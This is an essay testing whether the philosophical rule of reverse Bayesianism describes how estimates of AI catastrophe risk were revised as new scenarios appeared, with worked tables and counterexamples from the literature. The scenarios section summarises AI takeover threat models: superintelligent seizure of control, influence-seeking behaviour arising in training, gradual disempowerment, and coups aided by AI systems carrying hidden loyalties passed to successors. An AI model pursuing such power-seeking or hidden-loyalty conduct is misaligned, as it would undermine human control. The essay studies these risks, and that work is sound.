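# Did AI risk estimates rescale proportionally when new scenarios were recognised? Testing reverse Bayesianism

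## What is reverse Bayesianism, and why apply it to AI risk?

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for revising probabilities when a person recognises a possibility they had never considered. The person makes room for the new possibility by lowering the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. If one old possibility was twice as likely as another before the discovery, it is still twice as likely afterwards. The rule comes from economics, where Karni and Vierø (2013) derived it in *Reverse Bayesianism* from assumptions about how people choose between bets.

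Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe are a natural place to look for reverse Bayesianism. People have made these estimates for years, while researchers kept describing new ways the catastrophe could happen. Anyone who had already assigned probabilities to the older scenarios then had to decide how much probability, if any, to shift to the new ones.

### Credences and ordinary updating

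A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, stated as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who is fairly confident of surviving until the next conference talk and less confident that the talk will go well. Credences are easiest to handle over a list of possibilities that is exclusive (no two can both be true) and exhaustive (at least one must be true), because the credences then add up to 100%.

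Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. Suppose a filmgoer has a credence of 45% that tonight's film is a thriller, 30% that it is a comedy and 25% that it is a drama, and then a friend who works there says it isn't a drama. The standard Bayesian response, conditionalisation, is to rule out the drama and divide the other two credences by their total, 75%. The thriller rises to 45/75, or 60%, and the comedy to 40%. The ratio between them stays at 3 to 2. The friend's news has no bearing on how likely a thriller is relative to a comedy, so the filmgoer has no reason to change that ratio.

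Conditioning only removes possibilities. A possibility with zero credence stays at zero whatever the person conditions on, and one missing from the list has no credence to revise.

### Awareness growth

Awareness growth means coming to recognise a possibility one had not considered, as opposed to learning whether a known possibility is true. For example, a filmgoer who had thought only of thrillers and comedies might read a review of a drama and realise that the cinema could be showing one. The filmgoer has discovered that their list of possibilities was incomplete, but hasn't learned that anything on it is true or false.

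Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of awareness growth. The drama is an expansion, because neither of the old categories contained it. A refinement divides an old category into parts, as when a filmgoer with poor French realises that the dialogue in a French film could be easy or difficult to understand. In their 2010 working paper, Karni and Vierø illustrate expansion with Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

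They also cover the case in which a person could have described a possibility but took it to be impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about water and yellow fever but gave a link between them zero probability. Conditionalisation cannot raise a credence from zero, so Karni and Vierø treat the discovery of such a link in the same way as the discovery of a new outcome.

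### The ratio rule

For any two old possibilities A and B that both had a credence above zero, the rule is:

p_new(A) / p_new(B) = p_old(A) / p_old(B)

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) explain the idea with an urn in *Reverse Bayesianism*, an experimental paper with the same main title as Karni and Vierø's. A person bets on the colour of a marble from an urn that they believe holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. Then they unexpectedly see someone add red marbles, and they may not know how many. If they guess 25, they now believe the urn holds 125 marbles, and their credences become 40% black, 40% white and 20% red. If they guess 100, their credences become 25%, 25% and 50%. Black and white stay equally likely either way, because nobody has added or removed a black or white marble.

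When an urn has equal numbers of black and white marbles, taking equal amounts of probability from each colour is the same as taking proportional amounts, so that example doesn't show which one the rule requires. Becker and colleagues also consider an urn with 70 black marbles and 30 white. If red now gets 20%, a proportional cut leaves black at 56% and white at 24%, which is still 7 to 3. Taking ten percentage points from each colour would instead leave 60% and 20%, making black three times as likely as white without any new information about either.

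In general, if the new possibility gets a credence of q, the person multiplies every old credence by 1 − q. The name of the rule comes from running this backwards. Suppose that someone draws a marble from the enlarged urn and truthfully reports that it isn't red. The person conditionalises, which means dividing the credences in black and white by 1 − q, and arrives back at 70% and 30%. In symbols:

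p_old(A) = p_new(A | one of the old possibilities is true)

In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person gets new credences by conditioning the old ones on what they have learned. In reverse Bayesianism, conditioning the new credences on the old list of scenarios gives back the old credences.

The rule does not set a value for q. Karni and Vierø grant that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it does not explain where the first set of probabilities comes from. A forecaster who gives a newly recognised route to AI catastrophe 1% and another who gives it 40% can both be following the rule exactly. A test can therefore detect a departure from the rule only by checking the ratios among the old possibilities, not the size of the new credence.

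Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume that if two bets pay differently on black and white but the same amount on red, someone who preferred the first bet before the red marbles appeared will still prefer it afterwards, because the bets differ only on the old colours. They also assume that the person's taste for risk has not changed. Choices among enough such bets determine how likely the person thinks black is relative to white, so if none of the choices changes, the ratio cannot change either. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which is hard to dispute for marbles, but Steele and Stefánsson deny that it holds for awareness growth in general.

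The rule covers comparisons between specific possibilities, but not between a possibility and its negation. In the even urn, the odds of "black" against "not black" were 50 to 50. Adding 25 red marbles changes them to 40 to 60, because "not black" now includes red. The restriction is harder to apply to AI, because "no catastrophe" can be read either as a specific possibility or as the negation of everything else on the list.

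### Five scenarios and their dates

A scenario, in what follows, is one distinct way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers also use the term "threat model". Five scenarios, with the year in which a well-known statement of each appeared:

- 2014, sudden takeover. A single superintelligent system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and seizes control. The usual reference is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
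- 2019, the two parts of Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*. In the first part, machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, and the result is a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and these come to dominate AI systems and cause sudden breakdowns.
- 2021, multi-agent failure. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single human or machine agency is the cause.
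- 2025, gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need human work and thought. As AI replaces both, that dependence goes, and human influence goes with it, without any coordinated grab for power by the machines.
- 2025, AI-enabled coups. Tom Davidson and colleagues described how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could seize power with the help of AI systems loyal to that person alone.

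These years don't reliably mark when awareness grew, because something close to each of the five was in circulation earlier.

The sudden takeover scenario predates Bostrom's book. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, traces the conventional takeover account back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 work. Christiano presented the second part of his post as an instance of "optimization daemons", an existing idea about goal-seeking processes that arise inside a system as a by-product of training. He called the first part going out "with a whimper", a word Bostrom had used in 2002 for a slow existential catastrophe in which evolutionary pressures wear away human potential or values.

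Multi-agent failure has a similar history. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and notes that Bostrom's 2014 book featured such scenarios. In a November 2020 post, Critch argued for studying interactions among many AI systems. That post contained no concrete extinction scenarios, but the March 2021 stories did. A reader of both could reasonably see the stories as a more specific account of a risk that was already recognised.

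Gradual disempowerment has the longest record, which Kulveit and colleagues set out themselves. They list as predecessors Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy, Robin Hanson's 2016 account of an economy of uploaded minds too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, the first part of Christiano's post, and a 2023 classification by Critch and Stuart Russell that includes a category they say matches their own. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. So at least one researcher had given this scenario a high probability before it had its present name. *Why do we need social singularity?* nevertheless describes the gradual accounts as a class that emerged recently, and they probably did seem new to many readers.

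Coups are less clearly a new scenario. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate had often centred on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and cite economic work from 2018. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a list last modified in July 2024, has an entry for AI that empowers bad human actors and another for destructive competition between many parties. Neither of these older statements explains how a coup would happen. Davidson and colleagues added mechanisms, such as an AI workforce that replaces the soldiers and officials on whom even dictators depend, or AI systems with a hidden loyalty that they pass on to their successors. Whether these mechanisms create a new scenario or refine an old one depends on how broadly a person had understood "bad actors".

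### Whose awareness grew

Reverse Bayesianism concerns which possibilities an individual takes into account, and a publication date is weak evidence of that. The rule clearly applies to someone who knew only the takeover story and first met gradual disempowerment in January 2025, and, on Karni and Vierø's account, to someone who had heard the idea years before and put it at zero. But someone who already gave it 3%, and whom Kulveit and colleagues persuaded to give it 10%, has learned from an argument about a known possibility, which is the most Critch could have done in 2025.

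The scenarios also overlap, whereas reverse Bayesianism starts from a list of mutually exclusive ones. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies, even though AI still controlled military force in the end state. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly after the events he described. On that reading, part of the apparently new scenario described how the old one begins. In the same discussion, Wei Dai doubted that any single story could capture most of the probability and offered five more, including AI-powered persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano considered two of the five to be factors that would worsen the risks he had described and the other three to be separate problems, but Wei Dai questioned this division. If two well-informed people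 could not agree on which scenarios were new, survey respondents are unlikely to separate them more clearly. Coups raise the same difficulty, since a leader who uses AI to seize power and later loses it to the AI fits two scenarios.

Even so, awareness growth was not necessarily rare. Plenty of people presumably had a figure in mind for AI catastrophe, and some rough sense of how it would happen, before they first read about a production line of competing AI firms or a secretly loyal army. Credences have to sum to 100%, so any probability they then gave the new scenario had to come from other possibilities. The question is whether they took it from every old possibility in proportion, from the older scenarios alone, from the chance of no catastrophe, from one or two scenarios that the new one resembled, or from a residual "something else" that they had kept for the purpose.

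## What does each pattern of revision predict for the numbers?

A person who follows reverse Bayesianism should raise their overall estimate of AI catastrophe when they recognise a new scenario. The rule lowers the probability of every possibility they had already considered, including "no catastrophe", by the same proportion. If they think a catastrophe is unlikely, "no catastrophe" has most of the probability, so most of the new scenario's probability comes from it.

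### Why total risk rises

Let R be a person's total risk, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by any route. Let d be the probability they give to the new scenario (q in the marble formula). As with the marbles, the person multiplies every old probability by 1 − d. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) prove this for a newly discovered link between an action and an outcome.

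The older scenarios had a combined probability of R and now have (1 − d)R. Adding the new scenario gives:

R_new = (1 − d)R + d = R + d(1 − R)

Call this pattern full rescaling, since the new scenario draws proportionally on every old possibility, including "no catastrophe".

Suppose someone assigns 8% to scenario A, 4% to scenario B, 3% to any other AI catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, so their total risk is 15%. They then learn of a new scenario and assign it 2%. Under full rescaling, A falls to 7.84%, B to 3.92%, "other" to 2.94% and no catastrophe to 83.3%, while total risk rises to 16.7%. Of the new scenario's two percentage points, 1.7 come from "no catastrophe" and 0.3 from A, B and "other" combined.

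So a rise in total risk of any size can fit reverse Bayesianism, because a rise from R to R′ follows the rule if d equals (R′ − R)/(1 − R). For example, a forecaster who goes from 15% to 40% could be following it with a d of about 29%. But if a forecaster gives the new scenario a positive probability and their total risk stays the same or falls, they haven't rescaled fully, unless they also learned something reassuring in the meantime.

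The same new scenario should also raise low estimates of total risk more than high ones. If d is 2%, a person whose total risk was 2% goes to 3.96%, nearly double, while a person at 80% goes to 80.4%.

The effects of repeated discoveries compound. Five new scenarios that each get 2% on arrival would raise the total estimate of the person in the example from 15% to about 23.2% and lower A from 8% to about 7.2%. Karni and Vierø note that people often make several discoveries at once, and that the theory then requires the ratios among the possibilities recognised both before and after to stay the same. Someone who recorded probabilities only at the start and the end could still check the ratio of A to B, but not any ratios involving the scenarios that arrived in between.

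### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not set d, so it determines the probabilities in the example only once d is given. Chakravarty and colleagues call this partial identification, a term from econometrics, because the theory narrows down the possible answers without picking one.

They then propose an extra assumption that would complete the answer, called act independence: the outcome of one act, or course of action, does not depend on the outcome of another. They suggest that fracking and imports of liquefied natural gas probably satisfy it, because whether fracking contaminates groundwater is unlikely to depend on whether the imported gas causes a fire.

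Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance of a fire and has never considered contamination. They then discover that fracking can contaminate groundwater, and put the chance of that at 10%. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the two old possibilities, no fire and fire, from 80% and 20% to 72% and 18%, both now without contamination. The remaining 10% covers two new possibilities, contamination with a fire and contamination without one, and reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to divide it between them. The assumption of act independence divides it in the old proportions, giving 2% with a fire and 8% without.

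But the assumption doesn't supply the 10%. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns this number from the discovery itself. Act independence only divides d among several new possibilities, so it has no effect when there is a single new scenario that excludes all the others.

Many AI scenarios overlap, and overlap can hide proportional rescaling. Suppose the new scenario can happen alongside A and is independent of it. The probability of A without the new scenario still falls to 7.84%, but the person also gives 0.16% (8% of 2%) to both happening, which brings A's overall probability back to 8%. By the same reasoning, B returns to 4%. Total risk is still 16.7%. Anyone who looked only at the separate scenario estimates would conclude that the person had left the old estimates unchanged and simply added the new one.

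AI scenarios probably aren't independent, though. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from shared needles and catching it from unprotected sex, which aren't independent because both depend on how common the virus is. AI scenarios look similar, because several become more likely together if developers turn out to be bad at controlling their systems. The person then also needs to know how strongly the new scenario is correlated with each old one. Depending on those correlations, A's overall probability could end up anywhere from 7.84% to 9.84%, with total risk at 16.7% throughout, so even an increase in A's probability would be compatible with the rule. Mutually exclusive categories avoid this problem, and the comparisons below assume them.

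### Five patterns side by side

Full rescaling has four rivals, each with a different source for the new scenario's two points.

Under addition, the new scenario's two percentage points all come from "no catastrophe". The older scenarios keep their probabilities, so total risk rises from 15% to 17%.

Under rescaling within catastrophe, total risk stays at 15%, and the new scenario's probability comes entirely from the older scenarios. Their combined probability falls from 15% to 13%, so the person multiplies each by 13/15. Someone would revise this way if they had a firm view of how dangerous AI is but were less sure how the danger would come about.

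Under displacement, the new scenario takes its probability from one or a few of the older scenarios, perhaps because it resembles them. In the table below, A loses the full two points.

In the last rival pattern, the new scenario takes its probability from the catch-all, a residual category such as "something else" that covers whatever the person hasn't named. In the example, the catch-all is the 3% for "other", and the new scenario takes two of those three percentage points.

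| Pattern | A | B | Other | New scenario | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 8% | 4% | 3% | not on the list | 85% | 15% |
| Full rescaling | 7.84% | 3.92% | 2.94% | 2% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Addition | 8% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 83% | 17% |
| Rescaling within catastrophe | 6.93% | 3.47% | 2.6% | 2% | 85% | 15% |
| Displacement of A | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 85% | 15% |
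| Draw on the catch-all | 8% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 85% | 15% |

Three of the five leave total risk at exactly 15%, so total risk can't separate those from one another. Ratios can:

| Pattern | A to B | A to other | A to no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 2 | 2.67 | 0.094 |
| Full rescaling | 2 | 2.67 | 0.094 |
| Addition | 2 | 2.67 | 0.096 |
| Rescaling within catastrophe | 2 | 2.67 | 0.082 |
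| Displacement of A | 1.5 | 2 | 0.071 |
| Draw on the catch-all | 2 | 8 | 0.094 |

The ratio of A to B separates displacement from each of the other four patterns. The ratio of A to "other" separates a draw on the catch-all from full rescaling, addition and rescaling within catastrophe. To tell those three apart from one another, one needs the ratio of A to "no catastrophe", which stays put under full rescaling, goes up under addition and goes down under rescaling within catastrophe. (B would do as well as A here.)

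Comparing the wrong pair can hide displacement. If the new scenario had taken its two points from A and B in the proportion 2 to 1, the ratio of A to B would still be 2, and only comparing A or B with "other" would reveal the displacement.

Researchers often ask instead how likely each scenario is, given that an AI catastrophe happens. This probability is the scenario's conditional share. In the example, A's conditional share starts at 8/15, or 53.3%, and B's at 26.7%. Under full rescaling, addition, and rescaling within catastrophe, the new scenario takes some share c, and every older share is multiplied by 1 − c. The patterns differ in how c relates to d, but the rule doesn't determine the value of either.

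Suppose a survey finds new shares of 46.9% for A, 23.5% for B, 17.6% for "other" and 12% for the new scenario. These shares fit full rescaling if d is 2.0% and total risk is 16.7%, addition if d is 2.05% and total risk is 17.0%, and rescaling within catastrophe if d is 1.8% and total risk is 15%. Conditional shares can therefore show displacement or a draw on the catch-all, but distinguishing between the other three patterns also requires each person's total risk estimate before and after.

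Even then, full rescaling and addition are hard to tell apart. Their predictions for total risk differ by d times R, which is 0.3 of a percentage point in the example, and people rarely state probabilities that finely. The difference is larger for pessimists. Someone who starts at 50% and gives a new scenario 20% should reach 60% under full rescaling and 70% under addition.

### People who expect to be surprised

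Full rescaling shrinks the probability of "other" along with the rest. This is odd, because a person who includes a catch-all presumably does so to cover scenarios they have not yet recognised. The original theory does not allow for this because, as *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) points out, it does not include beliefs about becoming aware of new things.

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; journal version 2017), Karni and Vierø fill the gap with a residual consequence, an outcome described only as "none of the above". In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. The patient can describe success and failure, but a newly approved medicine might also have a side effect that nobody can yet describe. The patient can give this some probability without knowing what it would be.

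A discovery then describes part of the residual. The ratios among the possibilities the person could already describe stay fixed, as before. (So do the ratios among undescribed outcomes, but this doesn't matter when there is only one residual category.) But the ratio between the two groups can change, because the probability of the residual may fall, rise or stay the same. Karni and Vierø give geographical exploration as an example of a fall, since each region that explorers found left fewer to find. Their example of a rise is the discovery of the structure of DNA, which answered some questions but raised so many more that people's sense of their own ignorance grew.

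Treat "other" in the AI example as the residual, and let the new scenario again get 2%. The remaining probabilities depend on how much the person now keeps in reserve:

| "Other" after the discovery | A | B | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.04% | 4.02% | 85.44% | 14.56% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% | 85% | 15% |
| 3% | 7.84% | 3.92% | 83.25% | 16.75% |
| 4% | 7.75% | 3.88% | 82.37% | 17.63% |

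The 1% row is the draw on the catch-all from the earlier comparison, and the 3% row is almost the same as full rescaling. So a draw on the catch-all contradicts the original version of reverse Bayesianism but not the extended one. Total risk can even fall if the person concludes that hardly anything is left to discover. The ratios among A, B and "no catastrophe" can still be used as a test, because they stay at 8 to 4 to 85 in every row, whereas addition, displacement of A and rescaling within catastrophe all change them.

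This is difficult to apply to AI because Karni and Vierø's residual covers undescribed outcomes of every kind, good or bad, whereas "other" in a list of AI catastrophes covers only bad ones. Someone might assign 10% to developments they can't foresee without having decided whether these would be catastrophic, and a survey would probably record most of that 10% as "no catastrophe". If they later moved some of it to a new catastrophe scenario, the revision would look like addition.

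Karni and Vierø remark that the people in their original model never expect to discover anything new, even when they have done so before. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to many periods, with a decision maker who knows at each date that more discoveries may follow. Someone who has already added three or four new AI scenarios could reasonably keep some residual probability for the next one. If they do, later scenarios should move total risk less than early ones did, because more of their probability would come from the residual.

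### Whether the scenario was already inside an old category

The predictions so far have mostly been for expansions. The prediction is different for a refinement, where the new scenario was already inside an old category. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses a weather forecast to explain the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule for refinements. If a person had a credence of 20% in a cold and cloudy day and then realises that the day could be humid or not humid, their credences in the two kinds of cold and cloudy day should still add up to 20%.

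Fixed totals are a stronger requirement than fixed ratios. If the new AI scenario is a refinement, the probability of each old category should stay the same, provided that the category still means what it did before. The rule is again partial, since it doesn't settle how to divide each total among its parts. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* raises this question with the example of a person who is 80% sure that someone called Jan is on the political left, and who then starts to distinguish libertarians from authoritarians. The probabilities of left-libertarian and left-authoritarian should add up to 80%, but any split would satisfy this.

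Discovering a new course of action has the same effect in Karni and Vierø's original theory. Each old possibility splits according to what the new action would lead to, and the probabilities of the parts add up to the old probability. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a 2010 model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which the probabilities of a category's parts can add up to more or less than the category's original probability.

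Three of the rival patterns are refinements under another description. One is displacement of A. Suppose A was "bad actors misuse AI", at 8%, and the person then learns in detail how an AI-enabled coup might work. If they regard a coup as one kind of misuse, they divide the 8% into 2% for coups and 6% for all other misuse. Misuse in the old, broad sense still has 8%, and its ratio to B is still 2. But if a survey lists "coups" and "misuse" as separate items, it will record 2% and 6%, and the new scenario will seem to have displaced the old one, even though the person followed the rule and only the meaning of "misuse" changed.

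A draw on the catch-all is likewise a refinement of "other". Addition is a refinement of "no catastrophe" if the person had only ever meant "none of the catastrophes I know about". Gradual disempowerment may have worked this way for some readers. They could already have imagined AI running most of the economy, counted it as ordinary progress, and later come to see some of those futures as catastrophes. Their original 85% for "no catastrophe" would then divide into 83% for "no catastrophe" and 2% for gradual disempowerment.

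New scenarios also tend to come with arguments, so the person must take in new evidence as well as a new possibility. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) proposes a rule for this called extended Bayesianism. The person first extends the old probabilities to cover the new distinctions, keeping the total probability of each old possibility the same, and then conditions on the evidence in the ordinary way. In his example, a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. A doctor calls to say that C has two variants and that test results rule one of them out. If the patient divides C's 1/4 equally between the variants, the new probabilities of A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but C is now less likely relative to both.

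In the AI example, this is another way for total risk to fall. Suppose a person learns that A comes in two versions, assigns them probabilities of 6% and 2%, and in the same conversation becomes convinced that the less likely version is impossible. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.98 leaves A at 6.1%, B at 4.1%, "other" at 3.1% and no catastrophe at 86.7%. Total risk drops to 13.3%, although the person is aware of more than before.

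Piermont's rule barely constrains the new odds when the evidence cuts across every old category. If the person in the political example learns that Jan is an authoritarian, that rules out part of the left and part of the right. How the odds of left against right should change depends entirely on how the person divides each side between authoritarians and others. The old credences don't settle that division, so the rule allows almost any new odds. A claim such as "AI will soon do nearly all human work" is similar, since it bears on takeovers, coups and "no catastrophe" alike. Someone who accepted such a claim while reading about a new scenario could change all the ratios without breaking the rule.

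The hardest cases are discoveries that count as an expansion under one way of dividing up the possibilities and a refinement under another. Mahtani imagines a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and assigns a 50% probability to the singer being the landlord and 50% to it being Bob. As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" also gets 50%. The guest then realises that there might be a second tenant.

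If the guest was thinking in terms of landlord and tenant, this is a refinement: "tenant" keeps its 50%, which Bob now shares with the second tenant. If the guest was thinking in terms of landlord and Bob, it is an expansion. Those two should stay equally likely, for instance at 40% each, and "tenant" then rises to 60%. The guest can keep both ratios only if the second tenant gets a probability of zero.

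In estimates of AI risk, "no catastrophe" corresponds to the landlord, the older scenarios to Bob, and "catastrophe" to "tenant". Someone who starts by dividing catastrophe from no catastrophe will keep total risk at 15% and rescale the scenarios within it, while someone who starts from the full list of scenarios will rescale everything and get 16.7%. Both can claim to have preserved the ratios among their old possibilities.

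Philosophers disagree about how to deal with this. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the "refinement view", on which ordinary Bayesianism with catch-all propositions can handle awareness growth. If every discovery refines an old category, the only question is which one the new scenario came from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the revision into two stages and argues that we need an account of how the set of possibilities changed before we can state a rule for credences such as reverse Bayesianism. For AI risk, that means finding out what a forecaster included under "catastrophe", "misuse" or "other" before the new scenario was recognised, which published estimates seldom record.

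## When should the ratios change?

A person should keep the ratio between the probabilities of two old scenarios fixed if recognising a new one gives them no reason to favour either old scenario over the other. Most critics and defenders of reverse Bayesianism could agree on that. They disagree about how often this condition holds, and about whether someone whose ratios change has responded to the new possibility itself or to something they learned along with it.

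### The case for keeping the ratios fixed

Defenders start from conditionalisation, which Steele and Stefánsson break into two requirements. The person must become certain of what they have learned, and their credences conditional on it must stay the same. Defenders extend the second requirement to awareness growth, reasoning that someone who thinks of a new possibility learns that their list was too short but learns nothing about the possibilities already on it.

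Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Mahtani's main target, applies this reasoning to both refinements and expansions. It keeps the old totals fixed in a refinement and the ratios fixed in an expansion.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn defended the rule in 2016 for rival scientific theories. Physicists can judge how well each of two theories fits the data, and so how much more likely one is than the other. They can't do this for the catch-all, "some theory nobody has thought of", because it makes no definite predictions. As de Canson reports, Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none, and compare the explicit theories only with one another. On this view, formulating a new theory doesn't change how the two old ones compare.

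Some statistical models of discovery also obey the rule. Suppose someone has drawn two red balls and one blue ball from an urn whose colours they don't know. Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule gives the next ball a probability of 2/4 for red, 1/4 for blue and 1/4 for a new colour. If the next ball is green, the probabilities become 2/5 for red and 1/5 each for blue, green and a further new colour. Red stays twice as likely as blue because the green ball doesn't change the number of red and blue balls drawn. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* shows that the best-known models of this kind preserve the ratios, although a 1973 rule by Theo Kuipers does not. This is only an analogy for AI, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

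Karni and Vierø's derivation starts from choices instead. Its main assumption is a consistency axiom, which says that discovering a new possibility does not change preferences between bets on the old ones. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the other assumption, a stable taste for risk, is redundant, and Karni and Vierø acknowledge this in a later paper. The derivation supports the rule less than it may appear to, because someone who thinks the new possibility favours black over white has a reason to change their bets, and will reject the axiom for the same reason that they reject the rule.

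De Canson (2024) supports the rule less directly. She imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it could be a novel or poetry and has never heard of short stories. On her refinement view, this person already had a category for "something else", and learning about short stories divides that category in two without affecting novels or poetry. She doesn't argue for reverse Bayesianism itself, although Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, lists her and Roussos among its defenders. But if credences change only in response to evidence, and the discovery brings none, novels and poetry should keep their exact probabilities and therefore their ratio.

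The usual objection to her view is that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to "something else". She replies that people often have relevant evidence. If the book came from a friend who loves experimental writing, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry.

### The surprise party and the cinema owner

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in the settings its defenders had in mind, where the new possibility excludes the old ones. Their counterexamples concern new possibilities that bear on the old ones in other ways.

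In the first, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late. They become convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then points out that the two could be planning a surprise birthday party, which had never occurred to the person. Nobody has said that there is a party, but an affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and the change looks reasonable. Reverse Bayesianism forbids it, so Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule can't be a general requirement of rationality.

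A defender of the rule can reply that "warm friends" no longer means what it did. Suppose the person first assigned 80% to an affair and 20% to friendship, and now assigns 50% to the party. Under the rule, an affair falls to 40% and friendship without a party to 10%, which is still 4 to 1. Friendship in the ordinary sense rises to 60%, but only because it now includes the party.

Steele and Stefánsson call this way of saving the rule ad hoc, because the person would say they had been wondering about the same friendship all along. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no content, since no old ratios would be left to preserve. The reply's arithmetic is still sound, though, so a changed ratio may reflect only a change in meaning, as with "misuse" and coups.

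The cinema case is harder to answer in this way. A filmgoer who is considering thrillers and comedies realises that the language of a foreign film can be easy or difficult. They expect easy language because they think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and they associate easy language with thrillers, so they become more confident of a thriller relative to a comedy. The discovery divided the old categories without adding a third kind of film.

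A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that the filmgoer was correcting sloppy reasoning, since they already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a simple film from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer couldn't make that inference until they noticed that language was one of the ways in which a film could be simple. This seems right, and it makes the cinema their most persuasive case, because the filmgoer gets no outside information, reasons sensibly and still arrives at a different ratio.

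Their third example is less convincing. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, and they changed those opinions once they became aware of special relativity and accepted it. But accepting a theory involves evidence and argument, so the physicists had learned something in addition to becoming aware of the theory.

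### A coin and a flat

Mahtani objects that two cases can look the same formally but call for different revisions. In one, the shared flat described earlier, the guest who realises there may be a second tenant should keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of "tenant" rise.

The other is a fair ten-pence coin. A person gives heads 50% and tails 50%. They believe the tails side always shows a lion, so "lion" also gets 50%. They then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and lion were both already recognised and can't occur together, so the rule requires their probabilities to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 20%, heads and lion fall to 40% each, and tails rises to 60%. But a second tails design doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. Heads should stay at 50%, and Stonehenge's probability should come out of lion's 50%.

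The person's starting numbers and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both. She tests a restriction proposed by Steele and Stefánsson, which applies the rule only when the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the pair being compared. On their definition, a possibility that excludes both members of the pair always counts as irrelevant. Stonehenge excludes both heads and lion, so the restricted rule still puts heads at 40%.

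Mahtani suspects that the missing factor is the person's attitude to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. If the singer shouted from the shower that he was a tenant too, a first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who knows the flat well would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, but they were disposed to react differently, and she thinks such dispositions help determine how each should revise their probabilities.

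The two cases also differ more simply in that the person with the coin knows it is fair, which fixes heads at 50% whatever is on the other side, while the guest knows nothing comparable about landlords and tenants. Roussos builds on a similar idea in his two-stage account. He lets the person decide which old propositions carry over into the enlarged set of possibilities, but recommends doing this conservatively, without disturbing earlier reasoning about how the possibilities are related.

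This preserves the rule, but applying it requires knowing what the person was holding fixed as well as their probabilities. Richard Pettigrew is more sceptical. His *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* applies the standard arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth and finds that they constrain a person much less.

### Separating awareness from learning

The most important reply to the counterexamples, for testing the rule, is that they combine two events. The person first becomes aware of new possibilities, which leaves the ratios fixed, and then learns something that changes them. In the cinema example, the filmgoer would first divide thrillers and comedies into those with easy and difficult language, without changing the total probability of either genre, then think about the owner and raise the probability of easy language.

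Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply. They find the second step "odd" and hard to justify because no evidence arrives between the two steps. Mahtani makes a more technical objection to one version of the reply, in which the new possibility starts with a credence of zero, because conditionalisation could never raise that credence.

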